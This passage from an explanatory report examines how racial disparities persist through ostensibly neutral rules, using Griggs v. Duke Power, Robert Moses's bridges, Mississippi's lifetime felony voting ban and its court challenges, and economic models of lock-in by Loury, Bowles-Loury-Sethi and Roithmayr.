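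On 2 July 1965, the day the employment part of the Civil Rights Act took effect, the company added two tests for new employees outside Labor: the Wonderlic, a 12-minute test of general intelligence, and the Bennett, a 30-minute test of mechanical understanding. In September it let existing employees without a diploma qualify for a transfer by passing both. White coal handlers had asked for a way out of their department, and the company extended the offer to labourers. The pass marks were close to the national median for high school graduates, so about half of them would have failed.

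The diploma and test requirements at Dan River both excluded Black workers far more often than white workers. In 1960, 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, against 12% of Black men. The Supreme Court cited test pass rates of 58% for white people and 6% for Black people, but those figures came from another case, in which the tests included the Wonderlic and the Bennett, and do not measure results at Dan River.

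When the company dropped its colour bar in 1965, the change was something like a test of whether hostile designers explained the gap. If the bar had been the only obstacle, Black workers would have begun to move up. Only three had done so by 1968, and Judge Sobeloff, who dissented from part of the appeal judgment, wrote that in 1969 the plant looked much as it had before the Act. The Labor Department was all Black and the rest of the plant was nearly all white.

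Unequal schooling explains less of the disparity than one might expect. Three of the 14 Black workers had diplomas. If they had graduated at the same rate as white men in the state, about five would have had one. The other nine would still have been kept in Labor, because most white men in North Carolina had no diploma either. Schooling mattered more for some jobs than for others. According to the North Carolina African American Heritage Commission's *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the plaintiffs' education ranged from third grade to high school graduation, and coal handlers had to read manuals for heavy machinery. A man who had left school at eight or nine might have failed a fair reading test, and for him unequal schooling would have been the main obstacle.

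White workers without diplomas did better mainly because they already worked in the inside departments. As Sobeloff pointed out, an inside worker with a fifth-grade education could move to another inside department without taking a test. The appeal judges compared men hired before 1955, none of whom had needed a diploma. The company had put the white men in good departments and the Black men in Labor, and the new rule then kept the Black men there. Six of the plaintiffs were among these Black men, and the court ordered the company to waive the requirements for them. The old colour bar was still harming them, and being white had served as a credential in Ray's sense.

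The court refused to help four others, whom the company had hired after 1955, reasoning that a white man without a diploma would have met the same obstacle. That is the right comparison for direct discrimination, but it could not be tested at the plant because the Labor Department had no white labourers.

The way to check the untested assumption behind the diploma rule is to drop the rule and see whether the work suffers. The company in effect already had this evidence, because white workers without diplomas did the jobs satisfactorily. The company's expert began a study in 1966 of whether its tests predicted performance at Dan River, but had not finished it by the time of the trial.

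Present staff were also a source of bias. Jesse Martin had worked in Labor since 1953 and had a diploma, so he met the 1955 rule from the start. The colour bar explains why he was still there in June 1965, but neither written requirement explains why he stayed for the next 13 months. The company promoted him in August 1966, five months after the workers had complained to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces the Act. The plant was small, so there may have been no vacancy sooner.

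The managers' conduct makes that explanation harder to accept. Garrow (2014), in *Toward a Definitive History of Griggs v. Duke Power Co*, reports that when the agency's investigators visited in the spring of 1966, plant managers gave them misleading answers. Officials at headquarters told them that the company had based promotions on test results, not race, for the past ten years, which the investigators judged completely false. Two days later, a vice president ordered every Duke Power plant to end segregated locker rooms, nearly two years after Congress passed the Act.

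Whether there was also a change of setting depends on when the diploma rule began to cover transfers out of Labor. Both lower courts wrote that it had done so since the 1950s. If so, the rule made little difference to Black workers while the colour bar held them back, and became the main barrier once the bar fell. The Supreme Court wrote that the company extended the rule to those transfers in 1965, when it gave up the bar. If that is right, managers put the new barrier in place just as they removed the old one, which looks much worse.

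On the lower courts' dating, the plant also shows a weakness in changing one thing at a time. Just before the Act took effect, dropping the diploma rule but keeping the colour bar would have let none of the 14 men move, while dropping the bar but keeping the rule would have let three move. A researcher who tried each change separately would conclude that neither obstacle mattered much, although removing both would have let all 14 compete. When either of two causes can maintain a disparity without the other, a researcher has to remove them together as well as separately.

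The courts found no intention to discriminate in the diploma rule or the tests. The company had adopted the rule nine years before the Act, it paid most of the cost for employees who went back to finish school, and the rule held back white coal handlers too. This is fair evidence about the diploma rule but weaker evidence about the tests, which the company introduced on the day the Act took effect. Sobeloff accepted that the company had not designed the diploma rule to evade a law that did not yet exist, but he thought motive was irrelevant, since a man who loses a job to a useless requirement does not care why the employer adopted it. The Supreme Court ruled for the workers in 1971 because the company had not shown that the requirements were related to the jobs.

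### Robert Moses's bridges

It is risky to infer a designer's motive from the results. Robert Moses was the official behind many of New York's parks, roads and bridges from the 1920s to the 1970s. In his 1980 essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, the political theorist Langdon Winner argued that Moses had built some two hundred overpasses on Long Island too low for buses in order to keep poor and Black New Yorkers away from places such as Jones Beach. Winner used the overpasses to show that a designer can build his prejudice into a structure that continues to affect people after he is gone.

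The story comes from Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses, *The Power Broker*. Bunk's *The True Measure of Robert Moses (and His Racist Bridges)* recounts that Caro's main witness was Sidney Shapiro, one of Moses's engineers, who told Caro that Moses had ordered low bridges to keep the buses out. Caro also quotes Lee Koppelman, a regional planner who noticed the bridges decades later and measured one with his arm. Caro reports that Moses had also blocked a railway branch to the beach.

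In *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, Joerges (1999) calls the story of Robert Moses's low bridges a parable, and compares its spread to the children's game in which a whispered sentence changes as it passes along the line. One German retelling makes Moses an architect and his parkways the only roads to the beaches. Winner's own version changed too. In a later preface to his book, titled *A Baleia e o Reator* in its Portuguese edition, he puts the bridges over the Long Island Expressway, though according to Latour, Moses kept to the normal height on the expressways.

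The low bridges also have an innocent explanation. The historian Thomas Campanella points out, in NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges*, that all the early American parkways excluded commercial traffic, including buses, because their designers meant them for pleasure driving. Moses copied the low bridges from parkways in Westchester County, north of the city. Latour accepts that Moses meant to keep trucks off, since this is in the plans, but dismisses the claim about buses full of Black passengers as "pure ideology".

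Planetizen's *Robert Moses, Robert Caro Back in the News* (2021) reports that Campanella then measured the 20 original bridges and overpasses on Moses's Southern State Parkway and 20 on other parkways of the time, and found Moses's substantially lower. This is a much better comparison than looking at who was on the beach, because the other parkways also kept out buses, so neither the fashion of the period nor the ban can explain the difference. The finding makes Shapiro's story more believable and counts against Latour's confident dismissal, but it isn't proof, because lower bridges might simply have been cheaper.

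The evidence that Robert Moses's low parkway bridges did any harm is weaker than the evidence that he meant them to. Even if the bridges had been higher, the ban would still have kept buses off the parkways. Buses could reach the beaches by other roads, yet few Black New Yorkers went to Jones Beach. The bridges may therefore have had very little to do with their absence, although Moses may well have wanted to keep them away.

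## How does a rule outlive the people who wrote it?

Mississippi's lifetime voting ban is Section 241 of the constitution the state adopted in 1890. It was still in force in November 2026, long after everyone who wrote it had died. Its purpose is not in doubt, because the state's own supreme court explained it in 1896.

### Choosing crimes by race

Black people were a majority of Mississippi's population in 1880 (Chin 2025, *Desegregating Criminal Codes, Root and Branch*). White politicians had won control of the state government by violence and electoral fraud, according to a 2023 opinion of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Mississippi, Louisiana and Texas. They wanted to keep control, but the Fifteenth Amendment to the US Constitution barred them from denying anyone the vote because of race.

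So the delegates to the 1890 convention looked for rules that would have much the same effect without mentioning race. According to Democracy Docket's *An Opportunity to Right a 130-year-old Wrong*, 133 of the 134 delegates were white. They adopted a poll tax, a literacy test and a requirement of two years' residence in the state. A federal commission later attributed the residence requirement to a belief that young Black people moved every year.

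Mississippi already had a law that took the vote from some criminals. The delegates rewrote it, replacing crimes they thought of as white with crimes they thought of as Black, according to the Fifth Circuit's ruling in *Harness v. Watson* (2022). The new list had nine crimes: bribery, burglary, theft, arson, obtaining money or goods under false pretences, perjury, forgery, embezzlement and bigamy. Murder was not on the list, though a man could lose his vote for life for lying to get a sack of flour.

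Designers who only wanted to keep serious criminals from voting would hardly have left out murder. Hostility therefore explains the choice of crimes, but not necessarily the ban itself, since Mississippi already had one before 1890.

Each crime on the list was a proxy for race, and the state's judges came close to saying so. In *Ratliff v. Beale* (1896), the Mississippi Supreme Court wrote that the convention had "swept the circle of expedients" to obstruct Black voting. The judges explained that the federal constitution barred the delegates from discriminating against Black people directly, so the delegates had discriminated against "characteristics" and offences they associated with Black people. Two years later, in *Williams v. Mississippi*, the US Supreme Court still upheld the state's voting rules. At the time, Chin writes, a neutrally worded law would survive a challenge unless someone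 could prove that officials enforced it unfairly.

### Why the list is still there

The Mississippi constitution is hard to change. Two-thirds of each house of the legislature must propose an amendment, and a majority of voters must then approve it. People who are content with the existing text don't have to do anything to keep it.

Mississippi has amended this section of its constitution three times, so the difficulty of amendment cannot fully explain why the list of crimes has lasted. In 1950 the state removed burglary from the list, by a vote of 66,077 to 14,362. In 1968 it added murder and rape, deleted the poll tax and cut the residence requirement to one year, by 136,846 to 59,888. In 1972 it lowered the voting age to 18. On each occasion the legislature could have proposed dropping the other eight original crimes, but it did not. The list has lasted partly because later generations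 kept it, as one would expect from Bonilla-Silva's theory.

More recent attempts at reform have also failed. A 2024 bill would have automatically restored the vote to people convicted of nonviolent offences such as writing a bad cheque. It died in the state Senate, according to The Marshall Project (2024), a news organisation that covers criminal justice.

Officials can enforce the ban without any opinion about race. A clerk needs only the record of a conviction to take a forger off the voting rolls, much as the managers of the Louisiana can factory needed only a list of starting dates. The constitution names ten crimes, but officials now apply the ban to 23 offences, including carjacking.

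The Sentencing Project, a research and advocacy group, estimates that the ban takes the vote from 68,731 people, about 3% of those who would otherwise be eligible (cited in Hutzler 2026, *Will Mississippi’s Jim Crow-era voting ban save GOP Senate seat?*). About 64% of them, or 43,744, are Black. Black people make up 36% of the state's voting-age population, according to a campaigner quoted in *Court Upholds Mississippi’s Jim Crow-Era Lifetime Voting Ban* (Burness 2024). On these figures, the ban disenfranchises Black adults at about three times the rate of other adults.

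These figures are uncertain because Mississippi does not publish a reliable count. Bolts' *After “Glimmer of a Moment,” Mississippi Once Again Shuts Out Aspiring Voters* reported that the Sentencing Project put the 2022 total at roughly 240,000. The real number cannot have fallen by more than two-thirds in two years, so most of the difference must come from how people were counted. The lower figure fits better with a separate estimate, which Burness cites, that about 50,000 people lost the vote between 1994 and 2017.

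People who have lost the vote have the strongest reason to want the ban repealed, but they cannot vote on it or for the legislators who could propose it. Someone who has served his sentence can regain the vote only through a governor's pardon or a bill the legislature passes for him individually. Burness reported in July 2024 that sixteen people had regained it through such bills that year.

This loss of votes can matter in a close election, although it is too small to shut Black voters out of power. In November 2026 Scott Colom, a Black Democrat, won a US Senate seat in Mississippi by 49.1% to 48.8% (Greene 2026, *Democrat Scott Colom Wins Nail-Biter Mississippi Senate Race*). The state had not elected a Black senator since 1874. Black Mississippians mostly vote for Democrats, and during the count Hutzler suggested that the ban might save Colom's Republican opponent. It did not, but a ban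 on 3% of potential voters could plausibly have decided a race that close. As a US senator, though, Colom has no vote in the state legislature, where any repeal would have to start.

The ban's defenders have also found better reasons for it than the original one. In 1965 the US Commission on Civil Rights complained that the convention had chosen crimes it associated with Black people and left off graver ones such as murder and rape. Rather than delete the old crimes, the state added murder and rape, which made the list look more like an ordinary response to serious crime. The poll tax had no such justification, and federal courts had struck it down by 1968.

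### Hunter, Ramos and the Mississippi rulings

Mississippi's admission of 1896 would count for little in court if judges looked only at a law's wording. As late as 1971 the US Supreme Court said that it had never found a law to violate equal protection solely because of legislators' motives. Then in *Arlington Heights* (1977), a case about a refusal to rezone land for housing, it held that proof of a racially discriminatory purpose could invalidate a neutral law. (Whether racial harm can be enough without such a purpose, as in disparate impact cases or the voting dispute in *Louisiana v. Callais*, is a separate question.)

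The Court applied this to a voting ban in *Hunter v. Underwood* (1985). Alabama's 1901 constitution took the vote from people who had committed certain offences, some of them minor, that its authors thought more common among Black people. The Court used a test with two steps:

- The challengers must show that race was a substantial or motivating factor in the adoption of the law.
- If they succeed, the state must show that it would have adopted the law without that motive.

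Alabama lost at both steps. It argued that the law had changed since 1901 because courts had struck out its most blatantly racist parts, such as the offence of interracial marriage. The justices held that Alabama's delegates had meant the law to discriminate and that it "continues to this day to have that effect". They expressly left open whether such a law would be valid if the state passed it again without the racist motive.

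In *Ramos v. Louisiana* (2020) the Court again dealt with a rule that had a racist past. Louisiana and Oregon were the only states that allowed juries to convict people of serious crimes without a unanimous vote. The Court struck down the rule because the right to a jury trial included unanimity when the country adopted the Sixth Amendment. Several justices described the rule's racist history, but the Court would have struck it down without that history. In a separate opinion, Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that the history still deserved attention because the states' legislatures "never truly grappled with the laws' sordid history in reenacting ...".

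Roy Harness and Kamal Karriem, two Black men who had lost the vote in Mississippi for forgery and embezzlement, used *Hunter* to challenge the ban for the eight crimes that remained from 1890, but not for murder and rape. The Fifth Circuit agreed that the convention was "steeped in racism" and that the ban would have been unconstitutional if the state had never amended it. But it ruled against them in 2022 because the state had re-enacted the whole section in 1968. The court based its decision on why Mississippi had adopted the 1968 version, and the men conceded that they had no evidence of racist motives in that year.

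That concession hurt their case, but it was consistent with their theory. If nobody had really reconsidered the eight old crimes in 1968, the motives behind adding murder and rape did not matter. The ballot supports this. Voters saw the new text in full, but not the existing text, and could mark "For Amendment" or "Against Amendment". Either vote in effect kept the eight old crimes. Judge Jennifer Elrod wrote in dissent that the state had therefore never re-enacted those crimes and was "stuck with its discriminatory intent".

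The majority replied that no precedent required a state to hold a separate vote on each crime. It also thought the 1968 changes counted in the state's favour, since the legislature was answering the federal commission's objections. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the court itself described the aim as, at a minimum, to avoid a legal challenge or "to win in court if there were such a challenge", and a legislature can want that whether or not it regrets how the list began.

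The court also said that Mississippi would have passed the second step of the *Hunter* test. A multiracial task force had reviewed the state's election laws in 1984, met federal civil rights lawyers and advised leaving the list "as is". But in the court's account, the main change people debated was extending the list to nearly all felonies. Their decision not to bar more people is little evidence that they had good reasons for barring people over the old eight crimes.

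The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023, and Sotomayor and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented. In a separate case, another group of Black Mississippians argued that a lifetime ban was cruel and unusual punishment, which the Eighth Amendment forbids. A three-judge panel of the Fifth Circuit ruled in their favour in 2023, but the full court reversed it in 2024 by 13 votes to 6. Judge Edith Jones, writing for the majority, noted that the court had already dealt with racial discrimination in *Harness*. She thought any change was a matter for the legislature, where the reform bill had just died. The Supreme Court declined to hear that case too.

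### When does passing a law again clean it?

Lawyers use the term *discriminatory taint* for the idea that a rule's racist origin can still count against a later version of it. Scholars who accept the idea disagree about what removes the taint.

In *Cleansing Animus*, Araiza (2023) agrees with the Fifth Circuit that courts should look to the intent of the legislature that re-enacted the law. *Hunter* was different, he argues, because Alabama had left its law on the books without re-enacting it. But he would have courts examine the later decision using all the evidence *Arlington Heights* allows, including the law's racial impact, the history behind it and any oddities in how the legislature handled it. A judge using this approach in Mississippi could give weight to the strange choice on the 1968 ballot. Judge James Ho, who voted to uphold the ban, points out that the state also kept its constitutional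 requirement of segregated schools until 1978 and its ban on interracial marriage until 1987.

Murray (2022), in *Discriminatory Taint*, puts less weight on intent. He defines taint as a relationship that an outsider can observe between an earlier policy and a later, similar one. This continuity can make a policy suspect even if nobody now has bad intentions. A court then has to ask whether the later decision makers purged the taint or only laundered it. Mississippi's list has a great deal of continuity, since the state still takes the vote away for eight of the original crimes.

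Chin also proposes testing whether the state has ever searched its own code for racist laws. He draws on the school segregation cases, in which the Supreme Court told officials to eliminate segregation "root and branch" without waiting for each family to sue. A study costs little, he argues, so a legislature with a history of discrimination that has never ordered one has shown that it cares little whether its laws are racist. Mississippi could claim some credit on this test, because the legislators who followed up on the task force's work recommended repealing a voting rule that courts had found discriminatory. They would still have to show that they had asked where the list of crimes came from.

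The opposing argument is that present legislators should not have to answer for dead ones. In *Abbott v. Perez* (2018) the Supreme Court said that past discrimination cannot condemn a lawful act "in the manner of original sin", and that courts should presume a legislature acted in good faith until someone proves otherwise. The Fifth Circuit likewise dismissed Harness's argument as one about the "sins of the father". Striking down the list would also leave Black Mississippians no better off if the legislature then passed the same list for decent reasons. And a great many laws have ugly predecessors. In 1994 a federal appeals court refused to hold the racism behind a 1914 cocaine law against Congress's 1986 drug law, which seems right, since Congress had written a new law to address a different problem.

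The complaint about inherited guilt is less convincing when a law's text has not changed. A person who buys a stolen painting in good faith has done nothing wrong but may still have to give it back. Similarly, a court can find a law invalid without accusing current legislators of racism.

Applying the idea consistently is harder. Araiza describes how the justices argued over *Espinoza v. Montana Department of Revenue* (2020), which concerned a state rule against aid to religious schools. The rule had anti-Catholic roots, but Montana had readopted it in 1972. Justice Samuel Alito, a conservative who had dissented in *Ramos*, thought it was "not so clear that the animus was scrubbed". Justices Stephen Breyer and Sonia Sotomayor pointed out that Catholics had supported the rule in 1972.

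Their point suggests asking whether the people an old rule targeted had a real say in its re-enactment. In 1950 Black Mississippians had almost no say. By 1968 the Voting Rights Act had enabled many of them to register, but the legislature had only one Black member, and the ballot gave them no way to vote against keeping the old crimes.

### How Virginia's ban ended

Virginia also had a lifetime voting ban for people convicted of any felony. *Virginia Topples Its Jim Crow-Era Lifetime Ban on Voting* (Burness, 2026) traces the ban to openly white supremacist leaders in 1902. In January 2026, federal judge John Gibney ruled against it without having to decide what those leaders intended.

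Gibney relied on the 1870 law that readmitted Virginia to the Union after the Civil War. It allowed the state to take the vote only from people who had committed crimes that were felonies under the common law, the judge-made law America inherited from England. Burness (2026), in *A Voting Rights Promise, Betrayed for 156 Years*, lists them: arson, burglary, escape from prison, larceny, manslaughter, mayhem, murder, rape, robbery, sodomy and suicide. A judge can compare the state's list with this one to see whether it includes crimes the law does not allow. Re-enacting the state's rule with better motives would not have helped Virginia, because the rule would still have broken federal law.

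*Virginia May Automatically Restore Voting Rights After Prison. What About Mississippi?* (Bedillion, 2026) reports that the ruling gave the vote back to thousands of people and that Governor Abigail Spanberger restored it to more than 100,000 others. Many of the people helped by the ruling planned to vote in a referendum that November on ending the lifetime ban. It passed, leading by 55% to 45% on election night, and Virginians now lose the vote only while they are in prison. Nobody can say whether the restored voters decided the result. But in Virginia a judge and a governor let some of the people the ban had harmed vote on its future, which Mississippi has not done.

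Congress set nearly identical conditions for nine other Southern states, including Mississippi, but nobody had filed a similar lawsuit in any of them by the end of October 2026. A Mississippi case would probably help only some people. Forgery and embezzlement are not on the 1870 list, so Harness and Karriem could hope to vote again. Theft corresponds to larceny, which is on the list, so people convicted of theft probably could not, and neither could people convicted of arson, murder or rape.

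### What a ban without racist designers would do

The strongest objection to blaming the 1890 convention for today's gap comes from Ho's opinion in *Harness*. Harness's lawyers admitted in court that if Mississippi replaced its list of disqualifying crimes with a ban on everyone with a felony conviction, as the Constitution allows, the racial make-up of the people who lost the vote would be about the same. Ho concluded that the list no longer has any discriminatory effect of its own. If there is racism in the police or the courts, he wrote, "it is upstream from Section 241". He compared the state to an employer who holds a job fair without knowing that racist police have blocked the roads to it.

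In this report's terms, Ho is saying that the ban involves no direct discrimination and that any discrimination is systemic. His conclusion depends on comparing people who have lost the vote with other felons. A researcher who compared Black and white workers at Duke Power with the same diplomas would likewise have found that the company treated them alike. Across the whole population, the ban plainly falls more heavily on Black people. The employer in Ho's example is innocent because he does not know about the roadblock, but Mississippi runs the courts that produce the convictions and has known about the gap for decades.

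Still, Ho is right that a ban does not need racist designers to produce a disparity. Iowa is one of the few other states whose constitution takes away the vote for life for any felony. Its ban dates from 1857, when only white men could vote there, so the men who wrote it cannot have meant it to keep Black people from the polls. It now falls disproportionately on Black Iowans because the state convicts them at a much higher rate. Bans are common well outside the South. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal institute that tracks them, lists Idaho, Kansas and Wisconsin among the states that withhold the vote during prison, parole and probation. Only Maine, Vermont and the District of Columbia never take it away for a felony.

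A racially neutral ban could do more harm than Mississippi's. In 2016, Virginia's ban, which covered every felony, took the vote from 22% of Black adults, compared with 4% of everyone else. Mississippi's ban takes it from an estimated 5% of Black Mississippians, or just over. The figures come from different years and perhaps different methods, but Ho had reason to find it odd that Mississippi could answer Harness's complaint by barring more Black people.

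The length of the ban matters more now than the choice of crimes. Of the 68,731 people Mississippi bars from voting, 47,932 have finished their sentences, and most states would let them vote. Mississippi might have changed its law as other states did if its politics had not grown out of the 1890 convention, but Iowa has kept its ban without that history.

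## Can racial gaps last when every rule and person is fair?

Iowa's voting ban had no racial aim, but the police, prosecutors and juries behind the convictions may have treated Black Iowans unfairly. Some economists have asked what would happen if nobody at any stage discriminated. Under certain conditions, racial gaps would still not close by themselves in a few generations.

### Loury's doubt about equal opportunity

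The economist Glenn Loury wrote his doctoral dissertation about how income inequality changes over time, according to Clement (2014), *Interview with Glenn Loury*. Loury (1977), in *A Dynamic Theory of Racial Income Differences*, then disputed the usual view that the racial income gap will eventually disappear once the law has ended discrimination.

He assumed that ability is distributed the same way in every race and that employers pay equally skilled workers the same. In his model, young people decide whether to acquire the skills that better jobs require. This is easier for people who have more ability, have richer parents, or grow up in a better-off community.

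Whether the gap closes then depends on how families sort themselves into communities. Loury showed that it shrinks towards zero if families live among people with similar incomes, whatever their race. His result assumes that an extra dollar of parental income lowers the child's cost by less than a dollar, and that each further dollar helps less than the one before. A Black child and a white child whose parents are equally poor then face the same odds, so what happened to their ancestors gradually stops mattering.

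Now suppose that families live among their own race, a pattern Loury called "racialism" without meaning it as criticism. Past discrimination has left Black families poorer on average, so a Black child grows up in a poorer community than a white child whose parents earn the same. Equal opportunity laws may then fail to close the gap, and the result can depend on the ratio of Black to white incomes when discrimination ends. Incomes converge if that ratio is above a critical level, but otherwise they settle at a permanently unequal level, and the gap may widen along the way. In the most extreme case Loury considered, any initial gap, however small, becomes permanent.

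The laws Loury had in mind require employers to offer the same jobs to people with the same skills. A more ambitious kind of equal opportunity would give the same prospects to everyone born with the same ability. Loury thought this was impossible, because families and neighbours always affect what a child learns. He wrote that people may hope to rise as far as their competence justifies, but that "no one travels that road entirely alone". He suggested the term "social capital" for the ways a person's social position helps them acquire skills.

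### The skill of one's friends

Samuel Bowles, Loury and Rajiv Sethi made the argument more precise in *Group Inequality* (2014). In the simplest version of their model, each young person decides whether to train for a better-paid skilled job. Training costs less for someone who knows many skilled older people, who might explain what a course involves or help with the work. Anyone can borrow to pay for it, so poverty alone does not keep a group out.

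The skilled share of a young person's circle, *q*, depends on how far people keep to their own race:

*q* = *h* × (skilled share of own group) + (1 − *h*) × (skilled share of everyone)

Here *h* measures segregation, from 0%, where people make friends without regard to race, to 100%, where they know only their own group. *Segregation, Education Cost, and Group Inequality* (2023), a later extension, credits Bowles, Loury and Sethi with showing that high segregation can produce group inequality when young people's networks affect whether they train.

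A numerical example shows how this happens. A majority makes up 80% of the population and a minority 20%. After a long period of discrimination, 90% of the majority and 10% of the minority are skilled, and then all discrimination stops. Talent varies in the same way in both groups. A tenth of each group will train whatever their circle is like, and a tenth never will. Among the rest, every 10 extra points in the skilled share of their circle persuade another 20% of the group to train:

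share who train = 2 × *q* − 50%, but never below 10% or above 90%

Without segregation, everyone's circle is 74% skilled, which is enough for 90% of each group to train, so the gap disappears in one generation. When segregation (*h*) is 60%, the minority's circles are about 36% skilled, and 21% of its young people train. The next generation then knows more skilled people, so more of them train. When *h* is 80%, the minority's circles are 23% skilled. At that level, only the 10% who always train do so, and the next generation is in the same position.

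The table gives the percentage of the minority who are skilled. The majority's figure is 90% throughout.

| Segregation (*h*) | At the start | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 | Generation 4 | Generation 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 60% | 10 | 21 | 36 | 57 | 85 | 90 |
| 80% | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 80% | 25 | 21 | 14 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 80% | 40 | 46 | 56 | 73 | 90 | 90 |

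For a minority that starts at 10%, the gap becomes permanent once *h* passes about 69%. The last two rows show Loury's critical starting point. At 80% segregation, the minority catches up if just over 31% of its members are skilled when discrimination ends, and otherwise falls back. In this example, a programme that lifted the minority's skilled share past that point for one generation would close the gap permanently.

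Mixing does not always help. If the disadvantaged group made up 70% of the population, full mixing would put everyone in circles that were only 34% skilled. In the next generation 18% of both groups would train, and in the one after that 10%. The gap would close because the advantaged group had become less skilled. Its members would have a reason to oppose integration even if they had no prejudice, which fits Bonilla-Silva's point that races acquire different interests.

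Whether the gap lasts depends heavily on how strongly people respond to their circle. If a 10-point rise in the circle's skilled share persuaded only another 5% of the group to train, the gap would halve in each generation even under total segregation. For the gap to last, segregation must also stay high as people's circumstances change, and because everyone can borrow, skilled friends must provide something that a young person cannot buy.

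The assumption that skilled work has fixed pay matters less, because the gap can also last if the extra pay falls as more people train. Then, with enough segregation, equality between the groups becomes unstable, and a small lead for one group grows into a lasting gap.

People in this model still choose their friends partly by race, which one might call unfair. Loury distinguishes discrimination "in contract", which covers jobs, loans and housing, from discrimination "in contact", which covers friendships, marriages and business partnerships. The law can forbid the first kind, but a free society lets people choose their own friends, and few would call someone unjust for spending weekends with the people she grew up with.

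### Roithmayr on lock-in

Daria Roithmayr, a law professor at the University of Southern California, applies similar reasoning to American history. Her book *Reproducing Racism* compares white advantage to a self-reinforcing monopoly like Microsoft's. In her account, Microsoft gained an early lead through illegal conduct and then kept it because people wanted the software that others already used. She argues that white Americans gained their lead by acting as "racial cartels", such as the Chicago homeowners' associations that used restrictive covenants to keep Black buyers out and the white Democrats who ran whites-only primaries in Texas.

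Ordinary choices then preserved white people's lead. *Racial Inequality Lives On* (Silsby, 2014) reports Roithmayr's explanation that white people in well-paid jobs refer their friends for jobs, and those friends refer their own friends. Affluent white neighbourhoods fund good schools through their property taxes, and the pupils grow up to live in similar neighbourhoods. Parents with money also help their children pay for college or a house deposit. Roithmayr says that racial disparities now run on "automatic pilot" and would continue without intentional discrimination.

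*The Banality of Racial Inequality* (2015), a review by a Columbia law professor, illustrates Roithmayr's claim with an imaginary pill that makes everyone permanently blind to race and wipes out all memory and records of it. On Roithmayr's view, without further government action, the descendants of people who used to count as Black could stay disadvantaged indefinitely, because they would still have the same friends, houses and schools.

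Referrals alone are probably not enough to make a racial gap last. Roithmayr says that employers fill half of all jobs by word of mouth. If a firm with a 5% Black staff in a town that is 20% Black filled half its vacancies through referrals that mirror its staff and half through open, fair advertising, 12.5% of its recruits would be Black. Once it had replaced everyone, the gap between the firm and the town would have halved, and the next full turnover would halve it again. Only a firm that recruited entirely by referral would keep its original racial mix.

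McMillon (2024), in *What Makes Systemic Discrimination, "Systemic?"*, proves a more general version. If an injustice leaves a gap that would fade on its own, that gap can temporarily cause harm in another area of life, as when unjust convictions lead to fewer job offers. But this spillover alone cannot keep either gap open forever. To last, the gaps have to reinforce each other or themselves, for instance if unemployment in turn led to more convictions. Roithmayr's account is stronger when its parts form such a loop, with better jobs paying for better schools and better schools leading to better jobs.

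Roithmayr illustrates lock-in with the Pólya urn experiment. An urn starts with equal numbers of red and white balls. The experimenter draws one at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. The proportions swing widely at first and then settle, at a different level each time the experiment is run. When a reviewer simulated it five times, two urns ended with less than 20% red balls, two with more than 80%, and one with a little over 30%. Roithmayr compares the early draws to the period when cartels rigged competition between the races.

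The reviewer doubts that the comparison fits, because the draws are random and nobody rigs them. Another of the reviewer's simulations is stronger evidence against the idea that the past has fixed the result. It followed the usual rule for 100 draws, then added balls of a randomly chosen colour, and the urns drifted towards equal numbers of each colour. If an urn starts with one ball of each colour and holds 82 red balls out of 102 after 100 draws, adding another 100 balls of random colour would bring it down to about 65% red, and adding 1,000 instead would bring it to about 53%. The early lead therefore shrinks once the usual rule stops, but it takes a long time to disappear.

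Roithmayr's remedies would also change the rules. She favours "baby bonds", sums of money that children from families with little wealth could use for a house or education when they grow up. She also wants mostly white workplaces to recruit through networks that include people of color. She doubts small reforms would work, but judging by the urn model, a modest reform could if it changed who gets the next place and stayed in force for long enough.

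### A fair employer in an unfair system

One organisation may discriminate against someone who later deals with another that is fair. Bohren and colleagues have found a way to measure the harm that carries over into the second.

Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people apply to a company, all equally able to do the job. Sixty of the white applicants have done an internship, but only 30 of the Black applicants have, because the firms that offered internships discriminated. The company does not consider race. It hires 80% of applicants who have done an internship and 20% of those who have not:

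white applicants hired: 60 × 0.8 + 40 × 0.2 = 56

Black applicants hired: 30 × 0.8 + 70 × 0.2 = 38

Total discrimination is 18 points, and all of it is systemic, since the company treats applicants with the same record alike. As long as it relies on internships, it can give equally able Black and white applicants the same chance only by treating applicants with the same record differently by race. It would have to hire about 46% of the Black applicants without an internship, compared with 20% of the white ones. Bohren and colleagues call this "reverse" direct discrimination.

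Now suppose the company is also biased and hires only 60% of Black applicants with an internship. It then hires 32 Black applicants, so total discrimination is 24 points. The direct part depends on whose records one uses to calculate it. The bias lowers the hiring rate of Black applicants with internships by 20 points. If Black applicants had the same records as white applicants, 60 would have internships and face this bias, so direct discrimination would account for 12 points and systemic for 12. But only 30 have internships, which makes the direct part 6 points and the systemic part 18. Both calculations are correct, and averaging them gives 9 points direct and 15 systemic.

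Bohren and colleagues designed an experiment they call an *iterated audit* to measure both parts. They recruited 208 managers who were hiring and had experience filling entry-level jobs. Each manager read four made-up résumés and rated, from 1 to 10, how likely they were to hire each applicant. The researchers used the ratings to match managers with similar real candidates, so managers had a reason to answer honestly.

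An earlier field study had found that 34% of white applicants for entry-level jobs got past the first stage, against 14% of equally qualified Black applicants. The researchers built that result into three sets of résumés:

- One set had typically white names, and two résumés in six listed entry-level work experience.
- Another had typically Black names and the same amount of experience.
- The last had typically Black names, but only one résumé in six listed experience, to reflect the jobs that earlier employers would have denied these applicants.

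Managers rated the last set 0.46 points lower than the white set, and this gap is the total discrimination. The Black names alone accounted for 0.075 points. The remaining 0.39 came from the missing work experience, which was the result of other employers' discrimination. An ordinary study with matched résumés would have found only the small gap due to names.

The experiment gives stronger evidence that a gap can pass from one employer to the next than that managers were fair. Its margin of error allows for a direct effect of nearly half a point, which is as large as the whole gap. The systemic effect is significant only at the 10% level. The researchers also chose how much experience to take away, so we can't use the result to estimate how large the systemic part is in the real job market.

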